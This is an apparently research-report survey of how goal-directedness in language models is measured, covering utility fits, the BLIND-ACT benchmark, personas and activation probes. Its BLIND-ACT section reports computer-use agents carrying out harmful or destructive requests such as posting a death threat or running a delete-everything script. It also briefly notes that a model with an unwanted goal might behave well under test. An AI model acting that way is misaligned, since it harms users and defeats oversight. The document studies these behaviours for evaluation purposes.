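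The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they appeared to score below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower goal-directedness scores on Plan and Execute because they did no better than the other models on that task, despite being almost perfect at building towers in isolation.

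Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of a block when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm. A single reading at that height is typically off by about 1 cm, so the model had almost no basis for ranking those two blocks. Averaging nine readings of each would have cut the error to a third.

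To check whether a long context was hurting the models' performance, the researchers had the Gemini models do the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Motivational prompts had a moderate effect. On Information Gathering, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that the answer didn't matter lowered it, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level its measured abilities allowed.

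The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also mostly matched their rankings on two other tests, one of which measured how far a model would go in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. That consistency is the best evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model, but it comes from eight models and one toy environment. Attempts to include reasoning models failed because the models kept inventing the environment's replies. The eight models tested are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026.

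The researchers choose the goal for GD and assume that the model has understood it, so GD does not test whether the goal describes the model well. A short script that measured each block nine times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1, though the agent-or-device test would easily class it as a device. A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short, and a model that takes one reading per block might be pursuing "a tall tower, quickly" very well. MEG with an unknown utility function could detect that goal if the target variables included the number of steps. However, GD corrects for a weakness of MEG, which cannot distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the same problem for behavioural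 tests in general, since consistent failure may only reflect limited ability.

### Utility functions fitted to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, look for goals that nobody put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by replying only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. To the results they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

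P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have variances of one half and means one unit apart, the model chooses the better one 84 per cent of the time. This is close to the soft-optimal rule, with a bell curve in place of the exponential.

The fit improved with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), while random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

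The regularity makes the choices much shorter to describe. A table with one choice for each pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while a ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,800. But a device could produce the same ranking. A program that scored each outcome's description by how pleasant it sounded, and printed the letter of the higher-scoring one, would have equally consistent preferences. The agent-or-device test could not separate the agent description from the device description, because both consist of one number per outcome and a rule for comparing them.

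The relation to MEG depends on the target variable. The letter the model prints doesn't affect the outcomes described in the options, so MEG is zero if those outcomes are the target. If the target is the option the model names, the score can be high. A forecast that correctly predicts 94 per cent of firm choices scores 0.48 nats per choice better than coin-flipping. This goal concerns the model's own output, and it is nontrivial only because its description is short.

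The fit can also be accurate when the preferences are weak. Mazeika and colleagues converted each preference into a firm choice before testing the fit, so a model that picks x over y 60 per cent of the time counts the same as one that always picks x. MEG would be 0.02 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second. However, they report that larger models choose more decisively, so this is less of a problem for the largest.

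The published criticism focuses on the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the high-level findings do not replicate when a model may say it is indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with "equal preference" and "depends" among the options, and 48.2 to 100 per cent of each model's stated preferences were neutral. Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the options, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the two options, which removes the order bias.

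The criticism weakens any conclusion drawn from small differences in utility, including the exchange rates between lives. Indifference is not a sign of incoherence, though, because a utility function can give two outcomes the same value, and "depends" may be a sensible reply to a question with too little detail.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ask whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides further choices. They repeated the fitting for seven models in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies), and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out of the fit. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's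 own ranking. Three language models then judged pairs of pieces without seeing the promise, choosing the better one in each pair.

| What differed between the two prompts | Side whose wins are counted | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the top or bottom of the model's ranking | Top | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or none | Appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
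| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and the models' work was no better with 1,000 human lives at stake than with nothing at stake. The models could do better work, since the appeal to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. On the essay task, letting the models reason first made no difference.

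This experiment is closer to MEG than the fitting is, because it tests a goal on behaviour that the goal was not fitted to. The fitted preferences improve a forecast of which piece will win by about 0.0003 nats per comparison, while knowing which prompt contained the appeal improves it by 0.15. The models wrote worse when the same kind of sponsor offered to fund something harmful. This is evidence against the possibility that they cared about the outcomes but did not try harder because they treated the sponsor as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained against them. The outcome mentioned in the prompt therefore affected the work where reward training had probably addressed it, and had no detectable effect where the only evidence of a preference was a series of forced choices.

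The experiments did not include the newest and largest models because of the cost, and preferences might still affect behaviour in settings other than writing. In the settings tested, the fitted utility function describes how a model answers a questionnaire.

### Agents that carry on regardless

*Computer-use agents* are language models that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studies their "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's request whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behaviour. A language model reads the record of each attempt and decides whether the agent intended the undesirable action and whether it carried out that action. The model's verdicts matched human judgements 93.75 per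 cent of the time in a sample of 48 attempts.

| Pattern | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Copying a text file into a comment on someone's post, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is unclear | Running the script that "organises files" when there are two, one of which deletes everything | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible requests | Protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

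The nine models averaged 80.8 per cent for intention and 41.3 per cent for completion. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention at 63.3 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 95.5 per cent, and GPT-5 had 85.5 per cent. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, carried out the action only about a fifth of the time, but the judge found the intention in 84.4 and 88.8 per cent of their attempts, so they seemed safe because they were incompetent. Prompts that told the agents to consider safety and context, or to reflect before each action, reduced the rates but left a substantial risk.

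The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these figures are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. They also don't measure goal-directedness in the sense of MEG or the agent-or-device test. Every task contains a trap, so a program that mechanically carried out each instruction would score 100 per cent. "Do what the request says" is a short rule from inputs to outputs, like turning right at every wall, and an agent that follows it even when the result is absurd looks more like a device than an agent that stops to ask does.

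MEG would treat the three patterns differently. One impossible task is to create a swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory) of 20,000 GB. Some agents kept trying until the virtual machine would no longer start, but no action can achieve the goal, so its MEG is zero, as it was for the mouse in a grid without cheese. In the task with the confidential files, the same behaviour scores highly for the goal "everyone has full access" and, if MEG is given a sign, negatively for the goal "the files are safe". The user named both goals, and in the benchmark, the conflict between them counts as the failure. For the death threat, the score would depend on whether the target variables included the content of the file. An observer could test whether an agent takes that content into account by giving it the same instruction with a harmless file and with the threat, and comparing what it does.

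## How does a persona score?

To score a persona, an observer keeps the text that evokes it fixed, such as a prompt or the first lines of a letter, and scores only what the model does afterwards. This score can be very different from the score of the whole model.

### The seeker and the avoider

The following calculation is this report's own. A language model controls the mouse for 20 steps. At each step, it learns which side the cheese is on and moves left or right. Before the first step, it becomes with equal probability either a seeker, which always moves toward the cheese, or an avoider, which always moves away, and it keeps that persona throughout.

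For the goal of getting the cheese, each persona scores 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats, the maximum. (If MEG were signed, the avoider would score −13.9.) The whole model's score depends on what the observer lets the utility function refer to.

| Utility depends on | Best forecast | MEG for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese at each step, added up | A coin flip at every step | 0 |
| The whole sequence of 20 outcomes | A coin flip, then the same outcome 19 more times | 19 ln 2 = 13.2 nats |
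| The cheese and the character named in the prompt | Every move known in advance | 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats |

In the first row, the model gets the cheese half the time at every step, just as a coin-flipper does, so the best β is zero. It would still be zero if the cheese were worth more at some steps than at others.

In the second row, the observer can pick a utility function that gives 1 if all 20 outcomes are the same and 0 otherwise. The most random policy that always gets a utility of 1 flips a coin for the first move and then repeats the outcome. The model does exactly this, so the forecast loses only ln 2, on the first move.

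The third row follows MacDermott and colleagues in counting the instruction among the target variables. The utility function would then favour the cheese when the prompt asks for a seeker and disfavour it when the prompt asks for an avoider. This requires a prompt that names the character. If the model instead picks a character by chance as it makes its first move, there is no instruction to include, and no utility function can score above 13.2.

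The score of zero correctly measures whether the model favours cheese across its characters, while the 13.2 mostly reflects how regular its behaviour is. A utility function over whole sequences can reward any list of hits and misses, so a mouse that followed an arbitrary fixed list would score 13.9 under the same rule.

With utility functions this flexible, a model that is equally likely to become any of K characters scores at most ln K less than its characters do on average. For a thousand characters, the difference is at most 6.9 nats, however long the conversation. Over a long text, the model's score per step is therefore hardly lower than the characters' average, while its score for adding up the cheese can stay at zero forever. Anyone who reports a single number for a base model has to choose between these two scores.

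The agent-or-device test avoids the problem if it uses one record at a time, because a single run contains only one character. The seeker's record is the same as the reliable mouse's, so its probability of agency is 0.85. The avoider also gets 0.85 for the same goal, because with two actions the test can't distinguish fleeing from pursuit. An observer can correct this by allowing only mistake rates below one half and listing two goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it. The agent forecast still gives each record a probability of 1/21, so the probability of agency stays at 0.85, but nearly all the weight now falls on the right goal.

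Pooling runs from different characters makes the probability of agency misleading. Suppose the observer joins ten runs, five with each character, into one record of 200 moves, with hits and misses equally common on each side. The forecast for the goal of getting the cheese has a log loss of 141.1 nats, and the device mixture has 142.8. Coin-flipping does better than both, at 138.6. The probability of agency happens to be 0.85 again, but here it means only that the goal forecast is better than the device mixture.

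### A character that changes

A model can also change character partway through a conversation. Suppose it is a seeker for ten steps and an avoider for the next ten. In each half, the cheese is on each side five times. MEG for getting the cheese is then zero. The agent forecast with one fixed goal has a log loss of 15.2 nats and the device mixture has 15.9, both higher than the 13.9 for coin-flipping.

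The switching prior of Orseau and colleagues, which handled the triangle that changed balloons, works here too. With the two goals on the list, the forecast gives the change at step 11 a probability of 1/11 × 1/2 = 1/22, a penalty of 3.1 nats. The total penalty, including the other steps and learning the mistake rate, is at most 7.3 nats, and the probability of agency rises above 0.999. MEG can also return to its maximum of 13.9 if the observer adds the step number to the target variables, so that the utility function can reverse halfway.

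The characters that models play seem to fade over long dialogues. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of ordinary requests, such as planning a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. A language model judged the answers, and its ratings agreed substantially with a human's.

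The models stayed in character less as the dialogues went on, and this decline was faster when they were handling ordinary requests. Their answers to a personality questionnaire shifted from the character's traits towards those of the same model without a persona. The dialogues fit well within each model's context window, so the early instructions were still there. At the start, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than models without one, and this difference shrank over the dialogue.

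The switching prior applies here only if the observer lists the default assistant among the goals, because the characters revert to it. The prior also describes a sudden change, but the ratings fell gradually. The ratings are averages over many characters and models, so sudden changes at different times could still produce a gradual decline. If individual characters do fade gradually, scoring each stretch of the dialogue separately, with a β that falls from one stretch to the next, would describe them better than the switching prior.

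### Is the goal shorter than the prompt?

An observer who already has the model can describe a persona completely by giving its prompt. The persona's description length is therefore at most the length of the prompt, and its compression score is at most the length of the prompt minus the length of the goal.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a 114-word prompt describing Damien Kross, an evil character who takes pleasure in suffering and is disgusted by constructive work. At four tokens for every three words and the invented base model's 2 nats per token, the prompt is about 300 nats, or 430 bits. "Choose the more harmful task" takes about 20 bits, so on these figures the persona could score up to 410 bits for harm.

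A persona probably scores close to zero. Kosoy's definition uses the shortest description of any policy that does at least as well, and a model that follows instructions would probably do at least as much harm if the prompt just stated the goal. Like the search routine in the argument about short programs, such a model turns any short goal into a policy that serves it. Another of their prompts, "You adore cheese", is hardly more than a statement of the goal, so stating the goal directly would not make it shorter.

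The score would be higher if stating the goal plainly didn't evoke the character and it took a long prompt with many examples to do so. This is more likely with a base model, which may treat the statement as a line of dialogue and continue with a reply. Measured this way, a persona's score is how much harder it is to evoke the character than to state its goal, so it reflects how the model responds to prompts.

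If the model is not taken as given, the limit is far higher. A persona that plays chess well could score up to the combined length of the model and the prompt, but nearly all of that score would come from abilities that the model's other personas share.

### Personas that choose between tasks

Gilg and colleagues used their prompts to measure how much a persona's preferences differ from the model's usual ones. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which to complete. The pool included maths problems, stories, everyday requests and harmful requests. The model made these choices without a persona prompt and with six personas: a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. For each persona they fitted a separate set of utilities using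 a Thurstonian model, the bell-curve model that Mazeika and colleagues used for stated preferences.

The correlations between the seven sets of utilities ranged from −0.27 (the slacker and Kross) to +0.51 (the mathematician and the strategist). The correlation between Kross and the default assistant was −0.15. Utilities under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with those from no prompt, so the differences come from the content of the persona prompts.

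If both sets of utilities roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.15 means that Kross and the assistant put a random pair of tasks in the same order about 45 per cent of the time. Suppose each always picks the task it ranks higher, and the model is equally likely to adopt either persona. Each persona then scores 0.69 nats per choice for its own utilities. A single utility function for both can score at most 0.45 × 0.69 = 0.31, because it can only predict the choices on which they agree. The seeker and the avoider are a similar case, except that Kross and the assistant share some preferences.

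The researchers chose these personas because their preferences differed, so characters picked at random would probably agree more often. The measurements still suit MEG better than the forced choices between states of the world, because the model completes the task it picks. Its choice therefore determines which kind of task gets done, and that can be the target variable.

None of this shows that a persona would work harder for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in models without a persona and found no effect, and the experiments on personas have not included this test. An evil character that picks harmful tasks in a questionnaire might perform no better on them than on other tasks.

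### Base models in character

Prompts can also make base models adopt a persona. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further training. Each prompt described a person by one of 57 attributes, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, then gave four worked examples and a question with two possible answers. The researchers measured how far changing the attribute shifted the *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

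Base models responded to the persona. Further training changed the average size of the shift by a factor of 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model pair, and its effect varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, training on examples strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank for all three question types.

These measurements are the easiest to convert into MEG. When a soft-optimal policy chooses between two options, the log odds equal β times the difference in utility. Suppose switching from a cautious to a bold persona raises a base model's log odds of giving the bolder answer from −0.5 to +0.5. Each persona then gives its favoured answer 62 per cent of the time and scores 0.03 nats per question. If training makes the shift 4.96 times as large, each gives its favoured answer 92 per cent of the time and scores 0.42 nats. For small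 shifts, the score grows with the square of the shift.

Zhou and colleagues also placed a single trait inside a long profile of a person, and in the base models the trait kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone. The score grows roughly with the square of the effect, so a trait that keeps a tenth of its effect keeps about a hundredth of its score. (The researchers note that effects this small are sensitive to rounding errors.) A base model that reads a full biography may therefore behave as a recognisable character even though any one of the character's goals predicts almost nothing about its behaviour.

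A persona can also change a model's answers strongly without making them match those of the people it describes. In a comparison with American surveys, the models got the direction of a difference between groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed on it 95 per cent of the time. The effects also depended on wording, so a cautious persona's score may not hold if the persona is phrased differently.

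### The persona against the story

A persona's goal ought to predict what it does in more than one setting. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure, in which the player has to find the cause of a disease outbreak, fix a computer fault or solve a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, and at each turn the model chooses between reading a document, talking to someone, running a test and moving elsewhere. Three models played all three games with ten personas, such as one that "prefers learning through conversation", for 1,890 sessions in all.

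The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. In two of the three models, talking in the medical story and testing in the crime story went with a lower chance of success, so these preferences were not sensible adaptations to the task.

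Within one story, the personas affected behaviour. One model's success rate in the medical game ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the persona. But a program trained to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one story identified them in another only 10.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The personas that carried over had descriptions that named an action on the menu. When the researchers removed the action words from one such description but kept its psychological content, that persona's consistency across stories fell by 95 per cent.

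"Talk to people" is a goal about the system's own actions, and MEG usually excludes such goals. A one-line description of the system as a device also predicts the behavior just as well. So the part of a persona that stayed the same when the story changed was the part that looks least like a goal about the world.

*LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested persona instructions in positions from the board game Ludo. Most had weak effects. A "greedy" persona had the strongest effect, probably because its prompt named a concrete aim, to advance towards home. Telling one model, Haiku, to play safely had the opposite effect. In positions that offered a choice between a capture and a safe move, it captured 66 per cent of the time without a persona and 88 per cent of the time with the instruction. Its unsigned MEG for safety rises from 0.05 to 0.33 nats per choice, so the instruction would appear to have worked.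 The signed MEG falls from −0.05 to −0.33.

For a persona, the natural null model is the same model without the persona prompt, just as the base model was for a chat model. By that measure, the instruction to play safely moved Haiku by 0.13 nats per choice, in the wrong direction. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares responses with and without a persona on longer tasks, using role-play requests from real users. Responses with the persona showed more expert depth and closer attention to procedure, but they followed instructions less strictly and contained more made-up specific details. An observer could measure such a shift in nats and then check whether any one goal predicts its direction.

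### Which results could become scores?

| Experiment | What the researchers recorded | Score it could give | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Choices between tasks, for seven personas | MEG per choice; length of the goal against the prompt | Repeated choices on the same pair, to show how firm they are |
| Zhou and colleagues | Log odds of two answers | MEG per question, including for base models | A goal fixed before looking at the answers |
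| Wang and colleagues | Every action, and whether the model solved the case | Agent-or-device test; MEG for solving the case | The best action in each situation |
| *LUDOBENCH* | Moves in a game with known rules | MEG for winning or for capturing | Whole games, in place of single positions |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Ratings of how well the model stays in character | None as it stands | Choices that a goal could predict |

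The three games of Wang and colleagues would give the hardest test, because a persona's goal has to predict the character's actions in three different stories. The rival device description is a table of how often models read, talk, test and move in each story, whoever the character is. For most of the ten personas, the table would probably predict better than the goal, because actions depend much more on the story than on the persona. The exceptions would be the personas whose prompts name an action. For those, an observer would have to include "talks a lot" among the device descriptions before calling the character an agent.

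## Can evidence from inside the model settle what behaviour leaves open?

Some differences between systems never show up in what they do, or show up only in situations nobody has tried. Suppose one mouse sees perfectly but goes to the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. A second mouse always goes where it believes the cheese is, but its poor eyesight misleads it one time in five. Both score 0.19 nats on MEG for getting the cheese. If an observer could read each mouse's belief and compute MEG for the goal of reaching the place where the cheese seems to be, the short-sighted mouse's score would rise to 0.69 and the other's would stay at 0.19.

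Anyone who has a language model's weights can inspect its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Several groups have therefore searched activations for beliefs, plans and goals. They also do this because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out, a system with an unwanted goal might behave well in a test to serve that goal.

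### How far behaviour can predict

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can predict about an agent in a new setting. They assume a favourable case in which the agent has an internal model of the world that is right about the effects of every action in the setting where the observer watches the agent. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the observer sees the utility directly.

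In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1 and the rest at level 0. Treatment B works for everyone at level 1, and A works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take another drug, which keeps everyone's blood pressure at level 1. An observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

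1. The patients who were already at level 1 guarantee B a success rate of at least 0.4. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent at level 1, so in the AI's model B may work for all of them or none. B's overall success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.
2. By the same reasoning, A's success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. The ranges overlap, so B could be worse than A by 0.4 or better by 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that agree on every observation. In one, treatment A works for 20 per cent of patients under the new drug and treatment B for 80 per cent. In the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. Two AIs with these models would behave identically until the drug arrived and then choose different treatments. All three families of measures would give them the same score for any goal concerning the original setting, however long their behaviour was recorded.

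The observer can rule out an action if and only if some alternative's worst case is better than that action's best case. The theorem shows that otherwise some internal model fits all the data and makes the action the best choice. If a share p of the original patients had been at level 1, B's worst case would be p and A's best case would be p/2 + (1 − p), so the observer could rule out A only if p were above two thirds.

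Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds. In the table, a positive number in the second column would rule out A, a positive number in the third would rule out B, and −1 means the data provide no information.

| What the observer can assume | Least advantage of B over A | Least advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI knows the true effects in the original setting | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
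| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure has shifted for unknown reasons, and 90 per cent of patients are now at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row holds in general. If the agent knows only that some part of the world now works differently, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any action. The third row is relevant to chat models, where the reward that developers can see may differ from whatever the model pursues. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related gets −1 in both columns.

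An observer cannot determine some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the original setting. One example is whether the agent believes that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that the possible answers always span a range as wide as the whole utility scale, and that this range always includes no difference.

Watching the agent in several settings narrows the bounds, as does knowing part of the causal structure it assumes. An observer can also run the agent in the new setting, if that is safe. If it isn't, the remaining option is to find out which internal model the agent has, and Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage research on that.

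### A classifier for training signals

Xu and Rivera, whose ratio test for small decision problems came up earlier, have also tried to detect goal-directedness in a language model's activations. They reason that a goal is simple if it rewards only a few situations. A policy has to look far ahead to do well on such a *sparse* reward, whereas a *dense* reward guides it at every step. They regard next-token training as extremely dense, and suggest that it might produce a capable model that isn't goal-directed. Training that gives a single signal per reply would be at the sparse end.

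To test the idea, they trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's open model, on school maths problems. The loss counted either every token or only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations which kind of loss it had been trained with, and tested the classifier on models trained on a different set of maths problems. It was more than 70 per cent accurate and ranked the models correctly, with one-token models as the sparsest, then ten-token models, then every-token models. It also labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

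This is a real signal, but it probably has little to do with goals. The expected loss on a token chosen at random is the average loss over all the tokens, which is the dense loss. Both losses therefore favour the same predictions, but training on the sparse one is noisier. A classifier that separates the two kinds of model has learned to recognise noisy training, and neither kind has more reason than the other to care about an outcome in the world. Xu and Rivera caution that the classifier may have picked up quirks of their fine-tuning process, and that they haven't tested it across different types of model.

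Their simpler experiments support the same conclusion. In the problems with ten states, their classifiers could not distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. They could do so in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. But when the researchers changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the cab got stuck in loops and served no consistent goal, the policy's rating hardly changed. The rating seemed to depend on how often the cab stayed where it was. Xu and Rivera say that outside toy examples there is no agreed answer to check such a classifier against, which makes a failure like this hard to notice.

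### Beliefs and plans in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids this problem by assigning the agent a goal and looking for the beliefs and plans that serve it. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It sees the whole maze as text, with one token per cell, and moves one step at a time towards a goal square. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and six wall densities. The researchers made ten mazes for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

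The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest. Reflecting the maze, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was not relying on particular layouts it had learned, though a general route-finding rule would pass the same test.

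The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. However, only 2.8 per cent of all moves were non-optimal, and about half of random mistakes on a grid would bring the agent closer to any given cell. A clearer test used mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text.

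A utility function for this agent might therefore need a small term for keys. MEG would measure that term badly in the mazes without a door. If we count "picked up the key or not" as one decision, the 17 per cent pickup rate is far below the 50 per cent expected from uniform choice, and the signed score is −0.24 nats, as though the agent avoided keys. For a key off the shortest route, the baseline should be how often the agent enters that cell when there is no key in it, rather than uniform choice.

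To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from activations. From the activations at the last few tokens before the model began to reason, a probe had to classify each cell of the maze as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70 per cent of cells. In the mazes where that probe did best, a purely linear probe was right for 39.1 per cent. The probes placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but blurred them over several neighbouring cells and often missed walls.

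The researchers then checked the agent's mistakes against this blurred map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal in the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is the same distinction as the one between the two 80 per cent mice, here drawn from real data.

The evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because some wrong moves will be optimal on a wrong map by luck, especially in a corridor with only one other way to go. Overall, the decoded map also predicted the agent's moves slightly worse than the real maze did. On the decoded map 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal, against about 87 per cent on the real maze. If the decoded map were the agent's belief, it should have predicted the moves better. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reducing each blurred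 position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate cells for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze, but a longer list of candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time from activations at the end of the reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent from activations before it. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with the earlier activations, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent during the reasoning. The model seems to represent a rough map of the maze and a rough route before it reasons, and little more than the next move by the end.

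Uniform guessing is a weak null model here too, because routes tend to continue in the same direction and a probe could do much better than it by using that pattern alone. Finding the goal square's position in the activations also doesn't show that the model has a goal. The prompt states the position, so a model with no tendency to go there could still represent it.

### Information that the model doesn't use

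A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers swap activations between two runs and see whether the behaviour changes. In the maze study, they replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced all the layers together, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer at the description tokens comes close to showing the model a different maze.

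In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in more detail, in one 9 by 9 maze with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the probability of each possible state (where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open), and inferred the value of each state from the agent's choices. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best one, given the beliefs decoded by the probes.

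Suppose the goal square is worth 1 and every other square 0, and the decoded belief gives an 80 per cent chance that the goal is one step to the right and a 20 per cent chance that it is one step to the left. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a belief-action gap of 0.6. An agent that knew the true state could always get 1, so knowing the state is worth 0.2 more than the best move under the decoded belief. The gap and the value of knowing the state add up to the total expected loss of 0.8.

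The gap, the value of knowing the state and the total loss are averages over 3,194 decisions. Each is reported for a move the researchers forced before any reasoning and for the move the agent made after reasoning. The probe accuracies were measured only on states not used to train the probes.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
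| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe finds it within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better even though those beliefs had become vaguer. So the improvement probably doesn't come from a clearer picture of the maze.

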